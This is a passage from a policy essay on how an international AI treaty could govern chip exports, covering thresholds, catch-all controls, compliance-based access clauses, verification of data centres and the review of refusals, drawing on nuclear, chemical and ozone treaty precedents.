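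Smaller exporters have less to spend on these checks. In *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*, a note on an earlier American ownership rule, the law firm ArentFox Schiff hoped that officials would accept a public internet search from exporters without large compliance departments. The firm also asked how much checking the government expected, which the official guidance had not made clear.

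Some of the burden of end-use tests will fall on buyers. A seller that could face heavy penalties may spend weeks checking a customer that wants 10,000 chips, because the sale justifies the work, but it has much less reason to investigate a university in Dhaka that wants eight. The university may go without the chips and never receive a formal refusal, since no one will apply for a licence on its behalf. A list can have the same effect if even a small order of chips above its threshold needs a licence.

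### How quickly do lists go out of date?

The United States has taken about a year or more to tighten its chip thresholds, although suppliers often say that lists become outdated within months. Twelve months passed between the first thresholds and the 2023 rule that restricted the H800, and another eighteen passed before the government restricted the H20. In that time, Chinese companies bought large numbers of both chips.

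Performance measures for computers have stayed in use much longer than they should have. The United States once rated computers by a formula that couldn't distinguish between different designs and arguably understated some supercomputers. People had been suggesting replacements since 1999, including some that counted memory and connection speeds, but the formula wasn't replaced until 2006, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The Bureau thought all the alternatives raised problems of definition, but the government returned to memory and connection speeds in the H20 notice.

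A minimum threshold still covers faster chips, because every chip more powerful than the A100 is above 4,800. It goes out of date when designers improve chips in useful ways it doesn't measure, or when developers learn to do more with weaker chips. As ordinary computers improve, a club that never raised its threshold would eventually require licences for machines nobody considered dangerous, and treaty parties could fairly say that the restriction had grown without anyone deciding it should.

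A club would update its list more slowly than Washington does. Brockmann reports that the older clubs meet at most twice a year and need consensus. But the Australia Group can change its lists between meetings if no member objects to a proposal within a set time. An AI club could use the same procedure for chip thresholds, although one member could still block a change. An official letter can take effect the same day, so suppliers will want to keep the power to issue one for a chip like the H20.

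### Combining a list, a catch-all and an exemption

Listed thresholds and end-use tests work better together if each has a limited role. A published list of thresholds would cover most sales, and a catch-all end-use test would apply to buyers who plan to break the treaty. Small buyers would need no licence.

Besides calculation, the list should measure memory and connection speeds, which would have covered the H20 openly. Members should also count a buyer's total computing power, including from weaker chips. The American regulations already add up chips' ratings for some purposes, as the copy on CustomsMobile shows. On that measure, 20,000 H20s have a combined rating of 47 million, nearly four times the limit in the November rule, but that rule applies only to listed chips. If the club counted every AI chip rated above 1,600, a large order of H20s would need a licence whether or not anyone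 suspected the buyer.

The catch-all should cover only uses that the treaty prohibits, such as a training run above the treaty's limit or one hidden from its inspectors. Officials would then need evidence of such a use, and Chinese or Congolese ownership alone would not be enough. They could still send a seller an urgent notice about a new chip, but the notice should expire after a fixed period, perhaps a year, unless the members added the chip's characteristics to the list. Under this rule, the H20 notice would have lapsed unless the members had turned it into a published threshold.

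A narrow catch-all would also be easier for American allies to adopt. They would probably need new laws for any catch-all on AI, and a treaty would give their parliaments a definition to copy. A narrow catch-all would not satisfy a government that wants to slow China's progress in general. That government would have to defend that aim openly when members negotiated the list, or pursue it outside the club.

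The exemption for small buyers has a precedent in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. According to Wiley's earlier alert, *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, the rule would have let most buyers outside the embargoed countries receive chips with a combined rating of up to 26.9 million a year without a licence. That is about 1,700 H100s. The Bureau of Industry and Security would have counted purchases from all sellers and attributed them to the ultimate parent company, so a buyer could not multiply its allowance by setting up subsidiaries. The government never enforced the rule, so the exemption was not tested in practice.

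The annual allowance of 1,700 H100s was probably too generous for a treaty with strict limits. At 40 per cent utilisation, that many chips could do about 2 × 10^25 operations in a year, roughly what Belfield's figures give for GPT-4. The allowance also renewed every January, so a buyer could have had 5,100 H100s after three years. A club should instead limit how much exempt computing power a buyer has at any one time.

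Members could calculate the size of the exemption from the treaty's limit. Suppose the treaty prohibits uninspected training runs above 10^26 operations, and members want to limit each exempt buyer to a tenth of that in a year, in case several buyers secretly work together. At 40 per cent utilisation, the exemption would be a combined rating of about 12.7 million, or 800 H100s. This is close to the limit in the November rule and would probably cover nearly every hospital and university.

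If the treaty's limit were 10^24, the same calculation would allow eight H100s, or one server. A limit that low would require licences for many buyers who pose no danger, and the treaty's promise of access would depend much more on how quickly and fairly members handled their applications.

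## How can a treaty make access to AI depend on compliance?

From a published control list, a buyer can work out which chips need a licence, but not what it must do to be sure of getting one. The treaty has to settle that, and neither the NPT nor the CWC does it well. The drafters of an AI treaty would have to answer five questions in the access clause:

- What do parties get?
- Which governments get it?
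- What must they do to keep it?
- Who decides whether they have done it?
- What happens if they have not?

A treaty can promise a benefit fairly freely if suppliers can take it back from a party that cheats. If they can't, they will want much more assurance before they provide it.

### What parties would get

The benefits could be resources for building AI, use of finished systems, or money. Dennis and colleagues describe ways to share each in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*. Governments could pool chips for shared use, much as several states pooled money for particle physics at CERN, or subsidise cloud computing for developers in poorer countries. They could also share data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods.

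People can use a finished model through an application, connect their own software to it, or download its weights if the developer has published them. Companies could share money by pledging part of any very large profits in advance, or governments could tax AI profits and pass on some of the money through aid budgets or a global fund.

Money is the most flexible benefit, because a government that needs clean water more than it needs AI can spend the money on water. But rich countries have a poor record of paying. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid.

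*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Oxford's AI governance initiative, sets out three pillars: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing dangerous capabilities from spreading. Treating non-proliferation as part of benefit sharing suggests putting the limits and the benefits in the same treaty article. The NPT's drafters put them in separate articles, which suppliers and buyers have quoted against each other ever since.

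How much a supplier can take back depends on the form of the benefit:

| Benefit | Can the supplier take it back? |
|---|---|
| Use of a model over the internet | Yes, by closing the account |
| Rented computing power | Yes, but the customer keeps any model it has trained and downloaded |
| Delivered chips | Partly, by stopping further shipments, or by disabling the chips remotely if they have a mechanism for it |
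| Money | Only payments not yet made |
| Training for engineers and officials | No |
| Published model weights | No |

Delivered chips are the difficult case, because many governments want them and a supplier can't easily get them back. Suppose a party imports 10,000 H100s, passes every inspection for a year and then expels the inspectors. At 40 per cent utilisation, the chips do about 4 × 10^18 operations a second. They would exceed a treaty limit of 10^24 operations in three days, and a limit of 10^26 in just under ten months.

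Other governments would have time to bargain, stop further shipments and impose sanctions in ten months, but not in three days. Under a very strict limit, the threat of losing future chips is therefore a weak protection against a party that already has many.

### How two older treaties word the condition

Article IV of the NPT protects the right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "in conformity with Articles I and II". For a state without nuclear weapons, this mainly means keeping the promise in Article II not to make or acquire them. The phrase limits how a party may use the right, which covers a reactor that makes electricity but not one that makes plutonium for a bomb.

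The phrase omits Article III, which requires safeguards. A party that obstructed inspectors could argue that it still had the right, as long as nobody had shown that it wanted a weapon. The parties mentioned Article III when they restated the right in 1995, but that was a political decision and did not amend the treaty. The condition also applies only to the right, and the next paragraph, which promises "the fullest possible exchange", doesn't repeat it. Article IV doesn't name anyone to decide whether a party is in conformity, which is one reason suppliers and buyers still argue about it.

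Article XI of the CWC makes the parties' rights to trade subject to "the provisions of this Convention", so the convention's other provisions prevail if they conflict with the promise of access. This condition is wider than the NPT's and includes the duties to declare chemicals and admit inspectors. A party that hid a stockpile could therefore hardly rely on Article XI to demand supplies.

Article XII of the CWC also sets out a procedure for breaches. If a party fails to correct a problem by the Executive Council's deadline, the conference of all the parties can restrict or suspend that party's rights until it does. The parties used this power against Syria in 2021, but suspended its voting rights and not its trading rights. The procedure gives buyers a say in the finding and the accused party a warning. But it does not stop a supplier from refusing to sell to a party that the conference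 has never criticised, as members of the Australia Group still may.

### The Montreal Protocol's exemption for compliant outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a more precise condition that specifies the evidence required and who decides. Its parties must ban trade in the controlled chemicals with states outside the protocol. But paragraph 8 of the UN Environment Programme's *Article 4* allows trade with an outside state if a meeting of the parties determines that the state is "in full compliance" with the control measures and has submitted data to show it.

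The parties to the Montreal Protocol have repeatedly exempted states that comply with its controls from its restrictions on trade with non-parties. In UNEP's *Decision IV/17B*, they exempted Colombia from January 1993 until the protocol entered into force there. By the end of 1995, the protocol's Implementation Committee had considered data from 22 states and accepted 13 of them, according to *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (Victor, 1996). The exemption has also helped countries inside the protocol that were slow to ratify a later amendment, because Article 4 treats a state as an outsider for any chemical whose controls it has not accepted. UNEP's *Trade with non-parties in compliance with the Protocol* lists decisions on Poland, Portugal, Kenya and Bolivia, among others.

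An AI treaty could use the same device for governments that follow the rules but have not finished ratifying, or can't join. Taiwan, the most important case, is not an NPT party but accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States. An AI clause could refer to "jurisdictions" instead of "states", so that governments that don't recognise Taiwan could still accept its compliance.

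An exemption for outsiders that comply gives governments less reason to join, because they can trade freely without joining. The Montreal Protocol's parties could also judge compliance largely from figures on production and trade, but such figures would not reveal a secret training run. An outsider that wanted the exemption under an AI treaty would therefore have to admit inspectors, just as a party does.

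The protocol was more lenient with its own members than with outsiders. An outsider had to show full compliance before it could trade. When a member fell short, the Implementation Committee could only discuss the case, publicise it and recommend action to the full meeting. Victor explains that governments that doubted they could comply did not want a stronger procedure. The United States also became less supportive of one, because it didn't want to be found in breach over its payments to the protocol's fund.

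### Chip sales in the draft superintelligence agreement

A treaty can also make access depend on compliance through a presumption, which tells licensing officials what to do unless they have a good reason to do otherwise. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use this device. An international technical body would track AI chips and authorise their sale under these rules:

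| Goods | Sale between parties | Sale to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval | Presumption of denial |
| Equipment for making AI chips | No presumption; needs the Executive Council's consensus | Presumption of denial |
| Other advanced chips | No restriction | Only with authorisation |

The drafters treat chipmaking equipment more strictly than chips because it lasts longer. An AI chip is useful for only a few years, so a party that left the agreement with a stock of chips would soon fall behind, but a chip factory could keep producing chips for many years. The drafters worry most about a country that joins, builds its own chip industry under the agreement's protection and then withdraws. The Executive Council would therefore assess the risk of diversion or withdrawal before it approved a sale of equipment.

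The distinction is sound, and most countries would lose little from it, because few of them could use a lithography machine. China would lose the most. The Executive Council would at first consist of the United States and China, so China could join the agreement, accept inspections and still need American consent to buy a machine from the Netherlands.

The presumption of approval for chips doesn't guarantee that a party can buy them. It applies only to the technical body's authorisation, and governments could still refuse export licences. The Executive Council could also cap the world's annual production of AI chips, leaving room to replace old chips and expand modestly for approved uses. Countries that already had many chips could keep replacing them, while a country with none might be unable to buy any, despite the presumption, because the cap prevented manufacturers from making more.

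The drafters don't present this as finished law. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It described itself as illustrative and its drafters as not well versed in international law.

### An illustrative clause

An access clause could combine a presumption of approval with a finding by a treaty body, as follows:

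> 1. Every Party shall at all times have affordable access to AI systems for health care and disaster relief.
> 2. Parties shall approve exports of AI chips and computing services to a Party in good standing unless there is specific evidence that the export would assist an activity this Treaty prohibits.
> 3. A Party loses good standing only if the Compliance Committee finds that it deliberately broke this Treaty's limits or inspection rules, or failed to correct another breach of them after receiving any help it needed.
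> 4. The Committee may then order closer monitoring, a cap on new exports, or suspension of paragraph 2, and shall choose the mildest step likely to succeed.
> 5. Good standing returns when inspectors confirm that the breach has ended.

The phrase "at all times" guarantees a minimum level of access that nobody can suspend, even when a government is in breach. Patients are not responsible for a breach such as hiding a data centre, and cutting off a diagnostic model would do very little to stop a training run. The guarantee covers AI systems but not chips, because a clinic that uses a model over the internet gains nothing it could use to train another model. Published weights would also suit this purpose because suppliers can't recall them, though that is a drawback for benefits they may need to suspend. The treaty would need an annex of approved systems, because some models that help to design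 drugs might also help to design poisons.

The draft superintelligence agreement has a weaker form of this protection. Its technical body could let parties train medical models, even above the normal limit, but it wouldn't have to, and a country with no developers of its own couldn't use the permission.

The floor would change what companies do now. Dennis and colleagues note that in January 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all excluded Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria from their services. If any of these countries joined the treaty, suppliers would have to arrange an exception for medical use. The word "affordable" also matters, because a right to buy something at a price few can pay would not be worth much. At that time, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost 20 dollars a month, at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries, though prices for AI use have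 been falling quickly.

"Presumption of approval" applies here to the governments that grant licences, which fills the gap in the draft agreement. Paragraph 2 doesn't mention chipmaking equipment, so suppliers could keep judging those sales case by case. "Specific evidence" rules out refusals based on the buyer's nationality, a trade dispute or a wish to stay ahead. It would still allow a refusal if, for example, the buyer had given a false address for its data centre.

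Under paragraph 3, a party stays in good standing until a treaty body finds otherwise, so it doesn't have to keep proving to each supplier that it complies. The Montreal Protocol's committee is a reasonable model for that body. It had ten members, roughly balanced between industrialised and developing countries, and a government involved in a case could not help write the recommendation on that case. An AI committee would need more power, because its findings would take effect rather than serve as recommendations.

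Taking "the mildest step likely to succeed" lets the committee respond to small breaches. If it could only cut off a country's access entirely, it would probably do nothing about a late report. The draft superintelligence agreement also includes a range of responses, from extra monitoring to the surrender of hardware and calls for sanctions.

Paragraph 5 makes restoration depend on what inspectors find, so a supplier couldn't keep a country suspended to win some other concession. This rule works well for hidden chips, which inspectors can count once the party declares them, but badly for a model the party has already trained. Inspectors can confirm that the training has stopped, but not that the party has deleted every copy. The treaty would have to define the end of that kind of breach by something inspectors can see, such as permanent monitoring of all the party's large data centres.

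### Would suppliers accept a treaty body's findings?

No major supplier would let a committee order it to ship chips to a country it believed was cheating, so the illustrative clause doesn't give the committee that power. A government with evidence against a particular shipment could refuse it without waiting for a finding. But it couldn't treat a whole country as ineligible on its own authority. If American officials had evidence against one Malaysian company's order, they could stop it, but they would still have to approve a Malaysian university's order unless they had evidence against the university.

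A determined government could get round this by refusing every order separately and claiming evidence each time, so some review of individual refusals would have to catch that pattern. Suppliers would also have to show the committee some intelligence to get a finding, which they may be reluctant to do. But governments have given the IAEA satellite images and documents before, including about Iran's undeclared enrichment, and the agency has rules for keeping such material confidential.

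A breach by a supplier is harder to deal with than one by a buyer, because losing access is a serious threat to Bangladesh but a minor one to the United States. American companies depend on Taiwan to make their chips and on the Netherlands for chipmaking machines, so other parties could in theory withhold supplies, but it is hard to imagine them doing so. Under the draft superintelligence agreement, the United States and China could apparently each block a finding against itself, because the Executive Council acts by consensus. Buyers would have good reason to call that a double standard. Barring governments from voting on their own cases would be fairer, but Washington and Beijing might then refuse to join.

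A supplier's breach therefore needs a different penalty. For instance, if a supplier kept refusing exports without evidence, the committee could publish a finding against it and suspend its vote on new controls. These penalties are mild for a powerful country, but they would give buyers more recourse than they have under the NPT, where nobody has the job of deciding whether a supplier has kept its promise.

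### Breaches through lack of capacity

Poor countries may break the rules because they lack staff rather than because they have something to hide. This happened often under the Montreal Protocol, which required every party to report how much of each chemical it produced and traded. By 1994, 51 developing countries and nine others were late with their baseline figures. Richer governments also had trouble: Italy ran into bureaucratic problems, and the European Community struggled to track trade among its members. If the parties had treated every missing report as cheating, they would have punished many governments that had little to report.

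The protocol's fund first paid for help with reporting, through projects in which outside consultants often collected the data. It would cut off a developing country only if the country had still not reported a year after the fund approved its programme and the projects to build up its capacity were under way. The threat worked the one time the committee used it. After Mauritania repeatedly failed to report, the committee recommended withdrawing its status as a developing country under the protocol, which would have ended its funding. Mauritania sent the figures within days.

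The committee also invited 16 countries that had persistently failed to report data to explain themselves. Four didn't cooperate, but half of those it questioned brought data to the meeting or sent some shortly before. Victor cautions that the committee's direct influence was evident only where countries could comply fairly easily. Filling in a form is much easier than closing a chemical plant or giving up a national AI project.

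In 1995, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland, Russia and Ukraine admitted they were about to miss their targets for phasing out the chemicals. For the three with the costliest problems, Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, international funding depended on the committee approving a plan to return to compliance. Governments are more likely to report their own failures if doing so leads to money and a timetable for fixing them. An AI treaty could offer the same treatment to a country that found an unregistered data centre on its territory and declared it.

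The phrase "after any assistance it needed" in the illustrative clause follows this experience. A dishonest government could also use it to delay, by asking for more training while a secret project continued, so the clause allows an immediate finding when a breach is deliberate. The committee would have to infer intent from conduct, such as disguising a building and refusing to let inspectors in. Missing paperwork would suggest a shortage of staff rather than a deliberate breach.

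### Conditions that look like coercion

A government that depends on foreign AI has to worry about what its suppliers may demand later. Dennis and colleagues describe two ways suppliers could gain the leverage to make such demands. They could restrict a technology that would otherwise spread through ordinary trade, then offer to relax the restriction in return for an agreement that mostly benefits themselves. Or they could offer generous terms until hospitals and ministries relied on their systems, then threaten to withdraw the systems.

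Some officials openly value this kind of dependence. According to Lawfare, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that letting Chinese AI run on American chips would preserve American leverage and was better than pushing China to build its own. A page from Fudan University in Shanghai warns that a country's ability to train its own frontier models may come to depend on White House approval. China has an obvious interest in spreading that worry, but buyers elsewhere also have reason to share it, because Washington has changed its chip export rules several times since January 2025. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) similarly argue in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that rivalry between the United States and China significantly influences how AI's benefits spread.

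Any condition puts pressure on someone, so the treaty can't remove the objection, but it can limit the conditions to duties that every party accepted when it joined and that also apply to the suppliers. A ban on training runs above the treaty's limit would be allowed. A requirement to use only the supplier's cloud service would not be, nor would a ban on developing competing models below the limit. New conditions would need an amendment that buyers could vote on, so suppliers would lose the freedom they used in the nuclear case to add conditions through their club's guidelines.

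Some governments would still object, correctly, that the limits suit countries that already have powerful models. A clause on access can stop suppliers from asking for more than the treaty requires, but it can't correct any unfairness in the treaty's limits.

### When shared computing power adds to the danger

Chips supplied under the access clause could help a party do what the treaty forbids. Dennis and colleagues also warn that a country that sees no point in racing to build the most powerful AI because it is far behind may decide to compete if shared technology brings it close to the leaders. The leaders may then spend less time on safety testing. The researchers suggest that these harms could sometimes outweigh the benefits of sharing.

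Suppliers would probably prefer renting out computing power to shipping chips, because the cloud company could check whether a customer's work looked like a large training run and close the account if it did. But a government that wants independence would be paying to use a data centre that it doesn't own and that is under another country's law. A regional pool of chips might be an acceptable compromise if several countries owned it jointly, because no single country could take the chips and leave, and the foreign supplier couldn't switch them off alone.

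Switches built into the chips could make direct sales safer. Scher and colleagues would let the Executive Council disable chips remotely if it could not verify compliance. But buyers may not trust such chips. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips could report their location or let someone disable them remotely, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Nvidia denied the claims. CSIS points out that competitors may gain customers if buyers associate American chips with built-in enforcement. Buyers would more readily accept a switch that needed the consent of the treaty's committee than one that a foreign government or company controlled, but they would need some way to check that nobody else could use it.

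### What inspectors would have to verify

To apply the condition in the illustrative clause reliably, the committee would need to know where each party's large groups of chips are, whether anyone is using them for a prohibited training run, and whether the party has others that it hasn't declared.

The draft superintelligence agreement has the most detailed plan for tracking AI chips. Parties would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and would update the register every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and inspectors could watch the transfer. A university with a single server could stay outside the system.

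Inspectors could check how parties use their chips by visiting data centres, installing tamper-proof cameras, measuring power use and network traffic, and rerunning part of the declared work to see whether they get the same result. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips. Training a large model needs much faster connections than running one, so slow connections would let a data centre serve existing models but make large-scale training impractical. If inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

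Other treaties already use some of these methods. The IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. But nuclear inspectors look for a physical material, while AI inspectors would have to judge what a computer is calculating without learning the owner's secrets. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that chips secure enough for remote monitoring might be two to five years away, so inspectors would need continuing physical access until then.

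Inspections should depend on the kind of access a country receives. A health ministry that uses a foreign model over the internet has no chips to inspect, but the host country's inspectors can check the data centre that serves it. A country that imports 10,000 chips should expect inspectors on site from the day the chips arrive, because it could quickly use them for a prohibited run. The draft agreement gives an accused party five days to explain itself. In that time, 10,000 H100s could do about 1.7 × 10^24 operations, well over the draft's limit.

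Compliance is hardest to verify when chips are hidden. Under the draft, a party would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's call for an inspection, but the United States or China could block the call. Inspectors also need to know where to look. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 10,000 H100s is probably fairly easy to find, but that finding one with 1,000 is uncertain and finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

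The treaty's limit on computation determines how small a secret data centre inspectors must be able to find. At 40 per cent utilisation, a data centre would need about 8,000 H100s to do 10^26 operations in a year, but only about 80 to do 10^24. If the limit were 10^26, the committee could be reasonably confident that a party in good standing was not hiding a prohibited project in a secret data centre, and suppliers would have less excuse for refusing it chips. If the limit were 10^24, suppliers could always say that inspectors might have missed something, and that objection would often be reasonable.

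## What should the club publish, and how should it decide and review refusals?

The illustrative clause leaves one decision to the supplier's government, which may refuse a particular shipment if it has specific evidence that the chips would help someone break the treaty. The buyer will want to know what the evidence is and who can check it. Buyers of nuclear and chemical goods have no right to know either of these things, because the older clubs publish a lot about their rules but very little about how members apply them.

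### What the older clubs publish

An AI club would have five kinds of information to publish or withhold:

| Information | What the older clubs do | What an AI club could do |
|---|---|---|
| Control list | Publish it | Publish it, with a reason for each change |
| Grounds for granting or refusing a licence | Publish factors that officials should weigh | Publish conditions that a buyer can meet |
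| Membership rules | Publish them, but admit members by consensus | Also tell a rejected applicant which rule it failed |
| Figures on refusals | Publish none | Publish them every year |
| Reasons for single refusals | Share them among members at most | Give them to the buyer's government |

The clubs are most open about their lists, and this openness seems to have done them little harm. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, for example, explained in a few lines why it changed its entry on composite tubes, which can serve as rotors in gas centrifuges. An earlier revision had raised the maximum diameter of listed centrifuges from 400 to 650 millimetres, so the two entries no longer matched. The Australia Group (2024) also updated the published factors it uses to decide whether to list an item. Brockmann points out that these factors help outsiders predict additions and comment on them.

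The published grounds for refusing a licence are less useful to a buyer. The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) list factors for officials to consider, including whether the stated use makes sense, whether the buyer can store the item securely and whether another government has refused the same buyer. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) contain a similar list. Both lists are incomplete and don't show how much each factor counts. A buyer can learn from them what officials will consider, but not whether it has done enough to get a licence.

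Members have good reasons for keeping the details of refusals secret. The evidence may come from an informant or an intercepted message. An application contains prices, customers and plans that rivals would like to see. For this reason, the Australia Group requires new members to protect commercial secrets when they report a refusal. The details could also help smugglers.

These reasons hardly apply to annual totals. A club could publish how many applications its members received, approved and refused, and how long decisions took, with separate figures for treaty parties and outsiders. If only one company in Barbados applied, a national figure would expose it, so the club could group small countries together. The club should also count withdrawn applications. Otherwise a government could keep its refusal rate low by privately advising sellers to withdraw.

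### Criteria that a buyer can meet

The best precedent for a published standard of conduct is the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rule on enrichment and reprocessing, which can produce material for a bomb. The guidelines published by the IAEA (2003) only required suppliers to "exercise restraint" in transferring such technology, so a buyer could not know what it could do to persuade them to supply it.

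In 2011 the members agreed on a list of criteria, and EDAM (2012), a Turkish think tank, reproduced a letter announcing new text of this kind. Under the current version, in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023), a supplier should not authorise a transfer unless the buyer's country meets at least these criteria:

- It belongs to the NPT and fully complies with it.
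- It is not the subject of an IAEA report of a serious safeguards breach that the agency's board is still considering, the board is not calling on it to take further steps, and inspectors are able to do their work there.
- It follows the group's guidelines and has reported to the UN Security Council that it has effective export controls.
- It has an agreement with the supplier's government that covers peaceful use, permanent safeguards and resale.
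- It has promised the supplier to guard the technology to an agreed standard.
- It has committed itself to IAEA safety standards and follows the accepted safety conventions.

The country also needs an additional protocol or, until it has one, a regional system of nuclear accounting that the IAEA's board has approved. Argentina and Brazil run such a system together, and both belong to the group. A supplier group can therefore tailor its criteria to particular countries, but publishing them at least lets outsiders see this and object.

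Most of these criteria describe something a government can do and then prove. The one on safeguards is the most useful model for AI, because the supplier must rely on the IAEA's record instead of its own opinion of the buyer. Under this criterion, an earlier report no longer disqualifies a country once the IAEA's board or the Security Council decides that there are adequate assurances about its programme. The criterion on following the group's guidelines is harder to defend, because a buyer must adopt rules written by a club that may never admit it.

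Suppliers kept a lot of discretion, however. They should refuse a country that doesn't meet the criteria, but the words "at least" make the criteria a minimum. Each supplier may add conditions as a matter of national policy and may consider "any relevant factors". It must also satisfy itself that the transfer would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. The guidelines call countries that meet the criteria "eligible" for enrichment technology and even refer to their "rights", but no supplier has to sell them anything, so a country can't tell from the criteria whether it will be approved.

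An AI club could close this gap by making the criteria sufficient unless a supplier has evidence against the particular order. For a large order of chips, the criteria might be that:

- the buyer's country is in good standing under the treaty;
- the buyer has disclosed who owns it;
- the data centre is on the treaty's register and open to inspectors;
- the buyer has agreed not to move or resell the chips without permission.

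A buyer could check all four before it placed the order.

The nuclear guidelines also give officials options between approval and refusal. A supplier should seek a binding promise that an enrichment plant will not enrich uranium above 20 per cent, and should try to supply equipment in a form that the buyer can't copy. Similarly, an AI supplier with doubts about an order could approve chips whose connections are too slow for large-scale training.

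### Sorting buyers by country or by size

The United States took a different approach in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration withdrew that May. The rule sorted countries into three tiers, with close allies at the top and China and other countries under American arms embargoes at the bottom. Most of the world was in the middle, with caps on the chips it could buy.

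Under BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a company in the top tier could receive advanced chips without a licence if it signed a certificate promising, among other things, not to pass the chips to companies from outside the tier without permission, or to rent them to such companies for training the most powerful models. For a total of more than about 16,000 H100s, the seller also had to send the certificate to BIS. The company's ultimate parent had to have its headquarters in the top tier too, so a Brazilian company with a data centre in an allied country could not use this exception, however well it guarded the chips.

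The same rule also judged buyers by their security, which is a better test because a company can improve its locks and network security but can't do much about where its parent company is. BIS published security guidelines for data centres and created programmes through which companies in most countries could become approved buyers. Even a company from the top tier had to meet parts of the guidelines to store controlled model weights in a country outside that tier. A club could keep published security conditions like these and drop the tiers.

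Suppliers would object, reasonably, that the country matters too, because a hostile government could seize the chips from a company that had done everything right. Criteria about a government's conduct can address this. A government that admits inspectors and prosecutes smugglers gives suppliers some evidence about what it will do with a data centre on its territory.

A later American draft sorted buyers by order size. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) summarises press leaks about the draft, which the government withdrew on 13 March 2026 without issuing it. Buyers of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have had the lightest requirements. Larger buyers would probably have needed approval from the US government before seeking a licence. For orders of more than 200,000 chips, the host government would have had to give security assurances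 and the buyer to make a "matching investment" in American AI.

Size is a fairer starting point than nationality, because a bigger cluster can do more harm and every buyer can count its own chips. The investment condition would have undermined that fairness, since investing in American companies does not make a data centre safer. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, thought the draft could help stop chips from spreading to the wrong users, but he also said its worldwide licence requirements raised concerns that Washington meant to use them as leverage over allies.

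### How one refusal affects the next

Published criteria still leave members to decide each case, and two members may disagree about the same buyer. The older clubs deal with this through denial notices and the no-undercut rule. Suppose a German company wants to sell a fermenter to a laboratory abroad, and both Germany and Canada apply the Australia Group's rules:

1. German officials refuse the licence and notify the other members in confidence.
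2. The laboratory orders a similar fermenter from a Canadian company.
3. Canadian officials check the notices. The two sales count as "essentially identical" if the equipment has the same or similar specifications and is going to the same recipient.
4. If they match, Canada must consult Germany before it approves the sale, unless Germany's refusal has expired or Germany has withdrawn it.
5. Canada then makes its own decision, which may be to approve.

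The rule mainly makes sure that Canada hears what worried Germany. It doesn't give Germany a veto.

An AI club would need to adapt the rule. The Australia Group exempts refusals made under catch-all controls, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group only encourages its members to share information about such refusals. An AI club that did the same would miss cases like the H20, where the government stopped an unlisted chip by writing to the seller. A buyer could also avoid the "same recipient" test by placing its next order through another subsidiary, so members should match orders by ultimate parent company. They should also compare total computing power, so that a buyer couldn't escape the rule by ordering fewer, faster chips.

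Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group treat an earlier refusal as one of the factors against a buyer. They are also supposed to be especially cautious about selling sensitive nuclear technology to a country if more than one member has an active denial notice against companies or other bodies there. A mistaken refusal can therefore make further refusals more likely, and mistaken refusals by two members can affect sales to the whole country. The buyer may be unable to correct the mistake because it may not know that the notice exists.

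For this reason, a member of an AI club should have to tell the buyer's government whenever it issues a notice. The notice should also expire after perhaps two years unless the member renews it with current evidence.

Members should write the criteria together, decide applications separately and accept a common procedure for reviewing refusals. Voting on each licence together would avoid conflicting decisions, but none of the older clubs works this way. If the club decided by consensus, any member could block any sale, including a competitor's.

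### The attempt to give buyers a say

Negotiators came closest to such a procedure in the talks on a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention. Their March 1998 draft, in the BWC Ad Hoc Group's *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (1998), contained rival proposals in square brackets, which diplomats use for wording they have not agreed on.

Under one proposal, a buyer would state the purpose, quantity and location of what it wanted and supply an end-use certificate. Under another, governments would authorise a transfer only after determining that it was for peaceful purposes. The boldest proposal would have let parties agree on a system of end-user certificates to "replace all existing ad hoc regulations in the biological trade". Its supporters did not name the Australia Group, but the Group's controls would have been the obvious target. A supplier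 with suspicions about a transfer would have had to resolve them by consulting the other party.

By March 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text, which *The Composite Protocol Text* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) describes. Under it, parties would have kept their own export controls and annually reported their total exports of four kinds of dual-use item. They would have consulted each other about how the controls worked, and could have used these consultations to clarify the background to a transfer request. A party that thought a sale approved by another party might breach the convention could have raised it directly with the seller's government.

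A refused buyer could perhaps have used the general right to consult, but it would have had no right to written reasons or an outside ruling. The text was more specific about sales that a third country considered too dangerous. Pearson and colleagues still thought the text a reasonable compromise, because governments were tightening their controls on dual-use goods and would not realistically abolish those controls between parties. They expected suppliers to approve more sales as they learned more about how buyers used the goods.

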